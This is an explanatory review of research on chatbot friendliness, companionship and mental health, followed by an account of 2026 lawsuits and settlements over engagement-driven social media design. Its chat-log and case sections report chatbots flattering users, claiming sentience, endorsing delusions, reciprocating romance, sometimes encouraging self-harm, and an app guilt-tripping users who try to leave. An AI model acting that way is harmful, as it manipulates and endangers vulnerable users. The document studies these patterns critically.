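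The researchers controlled the model's friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding the full pattern (a dose of +1) made the model as friendly as possible, and subtracting it (−1) made the model cold and formal. At zero, the model behaved normally. The researchers estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was as friendly as their model at a dose of +0.28.

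In the first conversation, people found the friendly versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. But users of the friendly versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion. These effects were strongest at a moderate level of friendliness, about 0.5, and people liked the friendliest version less.

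A company that runs a test for only a few days therefore measures friendliness when its appeal is greatest. Tracking return visits for longer might not fix this, since people can keep coming back to something they enjoy less. The researchers looked for this pattern in individuals and found that 23% had become sadder about ending conversations while liking the chatbot less. They estimate that giving people a friendly version instead of a cold one would lead one additional person in every 23 to show the pattern, or one in every 11 if they also discussed personal problems instead of politics. The pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction, because it is based on ratings, not on lost sleep or missed work.

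The friendly versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but after the month their estimated effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed personal problems ended the month slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics. The personal conversations may not have harmed them, since a separate group that chatted only once ended the month about as well off as the people who discussed personal problems. However, the researchers didn't assign people to that separate group at random.

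Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to how much people liked it or how sad they felt when conversations ended. This is some evidence against the idea that memory makes people attached, but nobody in the study had to give up years of stored history to switch to a rival chatbot.

### More time, and mixed effects on loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

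The engaging voice raised use to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. At the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people with text. A design that increases engagement may therefore not always increase dependence. But the comparison is hard to interpret because the voices also changed how long people used the chatbot. Someone who types to it for six minutes a day may be keener on it than someone who talks to it for six minutes.

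The heaviest users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is correlational, because participants chose how long to chat. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but couldn't adjust for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that might make someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat.

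Across the whole trial, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused these changes.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no overall effect of Replika on loneliness or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their social lives, but the researchers didn't control who saw it that way. With so few participants, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit or harm.

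### Trials that found a benefit, and one of giving up AI

Some chatbots help people. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a well-being app with students at several institutions. Students with the app maintained positive feelings such as calm better than students without it, but the app had no effect on depression, anxiety or anger. Students used the app 3.5 days a week on average, although the study required only two, so an app can be both popular and helpful. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, finds stronger evidence for chatbots that deliver a specific therapy than for companion chatbots.

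AI companions can relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to one helped more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another experiment, texting a randomly chosen fellow participant every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. The paired participants had first met briefly in person, which may have given the humans an advantage.

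Most of these trials gave people a chatbot and told them how often to use it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) instead tested the effect of stopping, as the Facebook deactivation experiments had. The Stanford researchers recruited people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, about three times the average in the OpenAI and MIT trial, and randomly assigned some of them to give up AI assistants for a time. Those who abstained became less lonely and spent more time with other people.

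This trial is the most direct evidence that ordinary use of a commercial chatbot can affect people's social lives. It is more relevant to regular users than the Replika trial, which assigned people a chatbot they may not have wanted. But participants knew which group they were in and, as with the Facebook experiments, the trial can't separate the effect of the product from that of its tuning. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet may ask a colleague instead, whether or not the chatbot flatters its users.

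## Chat logs, surveys and case reports from chatbot users

To study breakdowns and long attachments, researchers have to rely on people who already use chatbots, using their saved conversations, survey answers and own accounts of what happened. Experiments can't ethically try to cause a crisis, and few chatbot experiments last longer than a month. The evidence from users covers real products and severe harm, but it rarely shows what the chatbot caused.

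### Nineteen people whose conversations went wrong

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization. One user came to believe they had invented faster-than-light travel. Another fell in love with a character from a screenplay they were writing with the chatbot's help. A third died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

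The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses romantic interest" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". There were too many messages to code by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score from 0 to 10 how well a code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. A score of seven counted as a match for most codes, but codes about harm required a nine.

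The team then coded 560 messages themselves, and Gemini agreed with the majority of human coders 78% of the time. Chance alone would have produced agreement of about 49%, so the researchers also report kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.78 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.57

The human coders agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.61. Gemini was less reliable on some rare codes. It flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers read all of them and confirmed only 82.

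The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one marker of sycophancy, but one of the markers is summarizing what the user said, which good listeners also do. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, which is more worrying. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%.

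The study has no logs from people who came to no harm, and it left out logs without signs of delusion, so it can't show whether flattery was more common in these conversations than in ordinary ones. About four fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained heavily on users' choices. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for much of this period, so it would probably account for most chats in any collection of logs. The researchers had too little data to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5, which also flattered users and endorsed delusions.

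### Why romantic messages go with long conversations

The study's best-known result is that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. The researchers estimated this with a regression across all messages, which in simplified form is:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (code present) + c × (position in conversation)

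In the regression, "Code present" is 1 if the message expresses romantic interest and 0 if it doesn't. A value of 1 multiplies the expected number of remaining messages by e^b, so a doubling corresponds to a *b* of 0.69. If 30 messages would normally follow at some point in a conversation, more than 60 would follow a romantic message there. Conversations went on more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

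A declaration of love may well keep someone chatting, but the result could also come from differences between users. A person with a free evening and nobody to talk to may be more likely both to flirt with a chatbot and to chat for hours. Suppose one user has a single conversation of 400 messages, every fourth one romantic, and another has ten conversations of 40 messages each, all about tax forms. On average, about 200 messages follow a romantic message and about 97 follow any other, because the second figure mixes both users' chats. Romantic messages then appear to double the length of the rest of the conversation, even if the first user would have written just as much without them.

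The paper describes adjusting for a message's position, which doesn't solve this problem. It also accounts for messages from the same user being related, but this changes the margins of error, not the estimate. A few people heavily influence the estimate, since one user supplied 31% of all the messages. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages, while the median had 14.

The chatbot misrepresenting its abilities was another of the strongest predictors of long conversations, but this result deserves little weight because Gemini's coding of such messages barely agreed with the human coders' (kappa = 0.08).

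The logs are better evidence of how the chatbots responded to romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. To find out whether such replies prolong conversations, researchers would have to vary them at random, as De Freitas and colleagues did with replies to goodbyes.

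### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend heavily on the survey question. The chat-log study cites one survey in which 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship, and another in which 8% of British adults used it for emotional purposes each week. Among American teenagers, one survey found that 13% use AI for emotional support, while another found that 52% regularly use it for companionship. Teenagers who chat with a fictional character for fun might count as using AI for companionship but not for emotional support.

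Much of this companionship takes place outside companion apps. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analyzes a survey of 467 American and British adults who use AI socially. About 75% named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT as their companion, and only 20% named a dedicated app. Respondents spent an average of 5.5 hours a week with their companion, but the standard deviation was 7.5 hours, so a minority must have spent far longer. In another survey of companion users, reported in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, only 15% used their companion daily, and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour.

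Hours and visits are also poor measures of what a chatbot means to someone. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use a chatbot the same amount can be using it for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central way of coping with emotions. A company that tracks only return visits would count all three as equally successful.

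### Confiding in a companion

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, studied people who use Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Its preprint, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), reports a survey of 1,131 American adults, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories.

Only 12% of the users surveyed said companionship was their main reason for using the app. But 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner", and 93% of those who donated chats had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Asking people for their main reason for using a chatbot therefore misses much of what they do with it.

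People who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. The difference was about as large as the one between single people and people with partners. However, people who used the app more intensively overall reported higher well-being.

The finding on disclosure concerns how much people tell the chatbot about themselves. If *d* is the number of standard deviations by which someone's disclosure exceeds the average, the estimated difference in well-being between companionship users and others is:

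difference = −0.28 − 0.38 × d

Companionship users with average disclosure score 0.28 lower on the study's well-being scale. Those whose disclosure is one standard deviation above average score 0.66 lower, and those one standard deviation below average score 0.10 higher, which is close to no difference.

This result depends on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose. When the researchers identified companionship users from their descriptions instead, the link with disclosure was weaker and could have been due to chance. The finding that companionship users had lower well-being is better supported, because it appeared with all three of the study's measures of companionship.

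A survey taken at a single time can't show that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, although Stanford University (2026), where the study's lead authors work, describes the finding as evidence of this. Suicidal thoughts came up in 18% of the high-disclosure conversations, and people who confide such thoughts were probably already unwell. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low well-being may lead people to seek companionship and disclose more. People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, but the researchers found no sign that chatbots made up for the lack of close relationships.

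A follow-up study can partly show what came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. After the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and later use, heavier use in the first survey had no direct link with well-being in the second, but they found a small indirect link through time spent with others in person. People who used the chatbot more intensively at the follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and people who spent more time with others had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a decline in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations.

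Even this small link is not clearly causal, because the researchers measured use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Moving to a new city between the surveys, for example, might cause someone to see fewer people, feel worse and use the chatbot more.

The study is more informative about why people keep coming back. By the follow-up, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI. The odds of continuing nearly doubled with each standard deviation of intensity at the start, which reflects how far the app had become part of someone's daily life. Seeking companionship or confiding in the chatbot made no clear difference. These results fit the economists' account of habit, in which case high retention would show that a product had become a routine without showing that it had improved people's lives.

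### How people describe their own use

For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who were already using general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks, such as schoolwork or planning, and had drifted toward personal matters without noticing. One realized this only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

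Many users had few alternatives. One had stopped therapy because of the cost, and another could not afford even a reduced rate. Others had moved away from their friends or did not want to burden them. Users valued chatbots because they were always available and never judged them. They also described becoming dependent on the chatbots and hearing only their own side confirmed, and some kept using them although they knew the risks.

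People who keep using a chatbot they worry about may not lack self-control. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the benefit of a visit depends on what else the person could do with the time. A chatbot can be a poor substitute for a therapist and still be the best choice for someone who can't get one. Vecchione and colleagues blame designs that optimize for engagement, but interviews with users can't establish why a company designed its product the way it did.

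People who call themselves addicted give bleaker accounts. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums. Some people escaped into role-play, some depended on a chatbot companion, and others could not stop asking the chatbot questions. In all three groups, the chatbot gave people exactly what they wanted with almost no effort on their part. Many described conflicts with the rest of their lives and relapses after trying to quit.

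The paper also quotes the message Character.AI showed in 2025 to people who tried to delete their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared", among other things. Unlike most of the evidence in this section, the message is direct evidence of a company making it emotionally harder to leave.

Teenagers on Reddit commonly describe stopping their use of AI companion chatbots when they recognize the harm, when they become more involved in life offline, or when the platform introduces restrictions (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots*).

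None of these posts can show how common the problem is. Shen and colleagues found theirs by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked". In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) started from a broader set of about 144,000 posts and comments on a ChatGPT forum. They estimate that addiction made up 1.4% of the discussion in threads about flattery and related topics, which is not the share of ChatGPT users who are addicted. Some isolated or traumatized users in those threads said they wanted the affirmation and found it helpful.

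### Whether it is an addiction

Shen and colleagues compare users' accounts with six signs that psychologists look for in behavioral addictions. The activity dominates a person's thoughts, alters their mood and interferes with their life. The person needs more and more of it, feels bad without it and relapses after cutting back. The accounts match these signs well enough to take seriously, but they are anonymous and nobody examined the writers. The paper cites critics who argue that there is too little evidence of serious consequences to call this an addiction.

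*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some researchers measure chatbot dependence by adapting scales for smartphone or social media addiction, while others develop their own. Some of the self-developed scales ask about symptoms such as craving and withdrawal, which may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. For example, an accountant who gets anxious when ChatGPT is down before a deadline might score high on "withdrawal", just as they might if their email stopped working.

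Other studies treat addiction and attachment as nearly the same thing. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes one study that defines addiction as excessive attachment and difficulty stopping. *Human-AI attachment* gives the stricter definition used in psychology, in which a person turns to an attachment figure for comfort, draws enough security from it to explore the world, seeks to be near it and is distressed by separation. Someone who merely enjoys talking to a chatbot every night does not meet that definition.

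The evidence behind these labels is weak. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) assessed 22 empirical studies and rated the evidence as weaker in 16 and moderate in six. Yan was the only rater, so another reviewer might have rated the studies differently. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of how people react when a companion changes or disappears, finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

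Regular chatbot use may still involve a self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues measured self-control problems in social media use without diagnosing anyone, and repeating their experiment with regular chatbot users would be more informative than another questionnaire about craving.

### Counting people in crisis

In 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* also reports. Some cases have led to lawsuits. Psychiatrists have seen similar cases. A study by Olsen and colleagues, cited in the chat-log paper, searched a large set of case notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

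Reporters can find only a small fraction of cases, so these counts show that such crises happen, but not how often. Dividing 50 cases by the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the time gives one in 16 million, which is far too low an estimate.

OpenAI can see many more conversations, and in October 2025 it published estimates alongside *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The table combines the percentages reported in The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) with the figure of 800 million users in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

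| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The Decoder's total of about three million people a week is correct only if nobody showed more than one of these signs.

Such low rates are hard to measure. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users who showed no signs of psychosis or mania, false alarms would make up 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points. The method could also miss people whose delusions sound like fiction or philosophy. The number of people at risk may be much larger than the number in crisis. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes experts who say that people prone to delusional thinking are among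 the most vulnerable to constant validation and may make up 5% to 15% of the population.

These are estimates of how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harmed. Some of the 560,000 would have had symptoms anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped others find care. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o in expert evaluations, but this doesn't mean that crises fell by as much. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that its benchmarks for these topics are deliberately difficult and that error rates on them do not represent average use.

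An invented example shows how misleading it can be to study only the cases that come to light. A million people use a chatbot, and romantic conversations make no difference to their risk of a crisis:

| | Romantic chats | No romantic chats |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Users who have a crisis | 100 | 900 |
| Share of those who hand over their logs | 20% | 1% |
| Logs that researchers receive | 20 | 9 |

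Suppose one in 1,000 chatbot users has a crisis, whether or not their chats are romantic, but those with romantic chats are more likely to come forward, perhaps because journalists and support groups look for such stories. Researchers could then find romance in 20 of 29 logs, or 69%, and might wrongly conclude that it raised the risk of a crisis.

Researchers can also underestimate a real risk. Suppose romantic chats triple the risk, so that 300 of those 100,000 users have a crisis, and 2% of the people in crisis in each group hand over their logs. Researchers would then receive six romantic logs and 18 others. Romance might seem unimportant because it would appear in only a quarter of the cases. To tell these situations apart, researchers need to know how many people had each kind of conversation and came to no harm.

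OpenAI could supply those numbers. It could also test what its models cause, because its A/B tests already assign users to versions at random. With 500,000 users in each group, a rate of 0.07% would mean about 350 people per group showing signs of psychosis or mania. If 420 people showed them on a more flattering version, the difference would probably not be due to chance. People might confide more in a flattering chatbot without being any more unwell, so OpenAI would also need to follow up with some of them. But even without follow-up, comparing the April 2025 update with the version it replaced would give better evidence than any collection of volunteered logs.

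## What courts and laws have made companies change

Courts can order companies to produce data that researchers can only ask for. In February 2026, a federal judge told Meta to redo its figures on how long people spend on Instagram and Facebook after state attorneys general argued that the company had skewed them downward, according to *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL* (Eslinger, 2026).

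Lawsuits also offer a rough test of why companies kept designing their products to increase engagement. If the reason was that harm to users cost the companies nothing, they should change once courts make them pay for it. If the reason was competition, each company should resist changing alone but accept more change once its rivals have to change too.

### How Section 230 delayed the lawsuits

For years, American courts dismissed most suits of this kind under Section 230, a 1996 law that prevents platforms from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. A person defamed in a Facebook post, for example, can sue its author but not Facebook. Courts extended this protection to recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled against victims of Hamas attacks and their families, who argued that Facebook's algorithms had helped spread the group's posts.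 Because a feed consists of users' posts, anyone harmed by how a company ranked those posts faced the same obstacle.

Some plaintiffs have gotten around Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, by suing over product design. Snapchat once had a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. In 2017, three young men in Wisconsin died in a car crash at over 100 miles an hour shortly after one of them opened the filter. Their parents sued over the filter, and in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) an appeals court let the case continue because Snap could have made its product safer without changing anything its users posted.

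Families and school districts then brought thousands of suits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. In November 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing many of them, ruled on the apps feature by feature. She let families sue over weak age checks, poor parental controls and filters that alter people's appearance. But she held that Section 230 protected the companies from claims that endless feeds and engagement-driven algorithms were defective, since both concern how a company publishes users' posts. In California's state courts, Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed a broader claim of negligence, as long as juries did not blame the companies for the posts themselves.

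Section 230 therefore explains part of the delay, because companies had little reason to fear a jury until about 2023. It can't explain all of it, because Meta and TikTok also ranked posts by engagement in Europe, where Section 230 doesn't apply. However, European courts rarely award the large damages that worry American companies.

### The verdicts of March 2026

The first of these suits to reach a jury came from a young woman known as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Snap and TikTok settled with her on confidential terms in January, just before the trial in Los Angeles (Spoto and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Settles Social Media Addiction Suit*). In March, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, as ABC News put it in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*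 (2026). The jury awarded $6 million and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm.

Meta's revenue was about $201 billion in 2025, or $6 million roughly every 16 minutes. The $6 million verdict mattered because similar cases were pending. If 2,000 similar plaintiffs each won as much, the total would be $12 billion.

A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta a day earlier and imposed $375 million in penalties. That case was mainly about whether Meta had misled the public about safety and exposed children to sexual exploitation, so it is less relevant to engagement. In August, the court also ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people, according to a headline in Tech Policy Press. EPIC, a privacy group, describes the combined $942 million as a judgment of nearly $1 billion. New Mexico has also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate data privacy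 case.

Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal in the Los Angeles case. Higher courts could still decide that Section 230 or the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers features such as endless scrolling. Thousands of other claims would then lose much of their value.

### What Meta agreed to in August

The states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, before Gonzalez Rogers. The California Attorney General's Office says the suit accused the company of using features that drive compulsive use and of misleading families about the risks. On August 26, Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to testify the evening before, according to PBS's *Meta reaches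 $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

The judge signed the settlement the same day, which made it a consent judgment, an agreement that a court can enforce. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months to make the product changes, so most of them are not due until late February 2027. They apply to users under 18:

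- A daily limit of two hours covers Instagram and Facebook together, and only a parent can raise it.
- Both apps interrupt continuous use after 15 minutes and again after 60 and 90 minutes, as Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) explains.
- Both apps are blocked by default from midnight to 6 a.m., and notifications are muted during school hours.
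- Like and reaction counts are hidden by default.
- Teenagers can choose a chronological feed that is not personalized.
- Filters that imitate cosmetic procedures are banned.

Within a year, Meta must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy.

Meta had already tested or adopted several of these measures, including hidden like counts, the filter ban and break reminders, and then dropped them or made them optional, so it knew how to build them long before it had to. It settled in the second week of a trial, which suggests that the threat of a verdict mattered more than any change in public expectations, though Meta could point to such a change. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also credits a bill then pending in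 California.

The table compares the judge's 2023 ruling on which features families could challenge as defects with what Meta accepted three years later.

| Design | Could families sue over it? (2023) | Change for teenagers (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks | Yes | Required level of accuracy |
| Appearance filters | Yes | Cosmetic-procedure filters banned |
| No default limit on time | No | Two-hour limit |
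| No block at night | No | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Feed without an end | No | None |
| Ranking by engagement | No | Teenagers may opt out |

Meta gave up more than the ruling suggested it would have to, since the time limit and the night block fall within what the ruling protected. The two features it kept are the most central to its business. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) likewise say in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the deal leaves Meta's core recommendation business largely intact.

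An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor can see raw data and internal documents, interview staff, and take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. Meta has to draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen, the former Facebook data scientist, expects the reports to be confidential, so parents would not see the data. Arturo Béjar, who testified at the trial, wants someone other than Meta to measure how much harm young people experience. Without such a measure, the auditor could find that Meta had installed every limit correctly even if teenagers were no better off.

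### What the money changes

Meta (2026) told investors that it will pay the states about $12.7 billion over ten years, plus $5.3 billion if its rivals meet certain conditions. These figures add up to $18 billion, slightly more than the $17.1 billion or $17.2 billion in press reports. The guaranteed part averages about $1.27 billion a year, which is 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, or a little over two days' worth.

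Meta expected to record a cost of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about 18 days of its revenue. Ten equal payments of $1.27 billion would be worth close to that amount today at an interest rate of 5%. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists the complaint that Meta pays too little for a company of its size.

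The size of the payment may matter less than it seems. Meta owes the guaranteed money whatever it does next, so the debt gives it no reason to change how it ranks its feed. A large payment can deter other companies and make Meta fear another lawsuit, but only the product rules directly change what Meta gains from keeping a teenager online. Under the two-hour limit, Meta gains nothing from a third hour because it can't show ads to a teenager it has locked out.

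That effect is limited to heavy users. Meta's internal target for 2026 was an average of 46 minutes a day on Instagram across users of all ages. A teenager who spends 46 minutes a day on Instagram and half an hour on Facebook would not reach the daily limit, and Meta would still profit from raising that use by 40 minutes. The pause after 15 minutes affects more people. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people who leave at a break were probably staying on impulse, so the pauses could reduce compulsive use even among teenagers far below the limit. How well the pauses work will depend on how easy they are to dismiss.

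### Paying the states to pursue Meta's rivals

Meta will release half of the last $5.3 billion only if YouTube limits teenagers to one hour a day, blocks use at night, checks ages, and pays $5.3 billion itself. It will release the other half only if TikTok does the same. If both agreed, the states would collect $5.3 billion from each of them and another $5.3 billion from Meta, $15.9 billion in all. If only YouTube agreed, they would collect $5.3 billion from YouTube and $2.65 billion from Meta.

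The states already had reasons to sue TikTok and YouTube, but Meta now pays them an extra dollar for every two they obtain from those companies. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a bounty for imposing rules on a company's competitors and has found no precedent for it.

Meta would also extend the night block and lower the daily limit if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all came under equivalent obligations. Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta's Historic Settlement with State Attorneys General* explains that this second phase begins only when each of the three has settled with the states, become subject to a law, or voluntarily adopted the rules and certified that it complies.

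The arrangement can also fail if a new, similar app attracts at least five million teenagers who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. The states may then no longer be able to treat the industry as covered. A companion chatbot might not count as similar, even if teenagers spent their time on it instead.

Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who run into limits on one app move to another. Experiments on adults partly support this. When Allcott and colleagues gave participants time limits, about half of the time people saved went to other apps. A rule for the whole industry could therefore protect teenagers better than a rule for Meta alone, and it would also keep Meta from losing them to TikTok.

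The clause is the best evidence so far that competition helped keep engagement tuning in place. Meta accepted some limits alone and made stricter ones depend on its rivals, as the payoff table for two competing companies would predict. But Meta asked for a common rule only once it was about to be bound itself. At that point it had an interest in burdening its competitors, whether or not they were why it had resisted before. If competition had been the only obstacle, Meta could have asked Congress years earlier for the same limits on everyone.

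### One rival and one state

TikTok was the first rival to settle with a state. On September 25, three days before a trial in Alabama was due to start, it agreed to many of the same measures for teenagers there, including a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., pauses and an optional feed that is not personalized. Teenagers' accounts will also be private by default. Keller found that some passages match Meta's agreement word for word but considers TikTok's commitments weak by comparison.

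Alabama receives $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (Jones, 2026) puts the threshold at 40 other attorneys general. The settlement therefore gives Alabama a financial reason to persuade other states to accept similar terms, including terms that Keller thinks they should question.

The Alabama deal does not appear to meet Meta's conditions. It allows two hours a day on TikTok, but the condition for Meta's last payment is a one-hour limit. The deal also covers only one state, home to about 1.5% of Americans.

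YouTube and Snap have settled with private plaintiffs. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reports that in November, Snap became the last of the four companies to settle with two teenagers who said that social media had harmed their mental health. Such settlements compensate the people who sued, but they don't bring YouTube or Snap under the rules Meta accepted, and they prevent a jury from deciding whether the products were defective. Meta's second phase was still a long way off in mid-November, more than two months after the company appealed to its competitors.

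### What stays the same, and what other laws cover

The judgment does nothing about infinite scroll, as Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix. It also leaves engagement ranking in place for every adult and for every teenager who doesn't turn it off. No one knows how many teenagers will turn it off, but no optional tool in Meta's internal figures reached 4% of young users. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, objects that the deal relies too much on parents and too little on changing the default algorithm. PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* notes that many other safeguards are on by default, which answers part of the criticism.

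Meta's obligations end after ten years. Claims by individuals and school districts continue, as does the suit against Meta by Florida, whose attorney general accused the other states of settling for "peanuts". Texas made its own deal with Meta for $1 billion.

Another objection is that the states got by contract what they could not have required by law. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked, on First Amendment grounds, a California rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta has now agreed to do this. Keller worries that such deals give the public, including the children they affect, no opportunity to challenge them. According to AEI's analysis, stricter age checks may also threaten users' privacy and anonymity. These concerns are serious, though a company can consent to limits on its own product but not on other people's speech.

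The same court let stand most of California's rules on what the state calls addictive feeds. Like New York's SAFE for Kids Act, the law bars companies from giving minors such feeds without a parent's consent. Both laws define an addictive feed by its use of information about the user, not by what it is designed to maximize. A feed that ranked posts by a teenager's survey answers about what was worthwhile could fall under the ban, while one that showed everyone the same most-clicked videos could escape it. This definition makes the laws easier to enforce, because a regulator can more easily tell whether a feed is personalized than why a company chose its weights. But the laws target personalization, only one of the things engagement tuning needs.

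In the main European action, the European Commission reached the preliminary view in February 2026 that TikTok's addictive design breaks the Digital Services Act, a law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommendation system. The Commission said TikTok had given too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It suggested that the company might have to disable infinite scroll over time and change how it recommends videos. TikTok rejected the findings.

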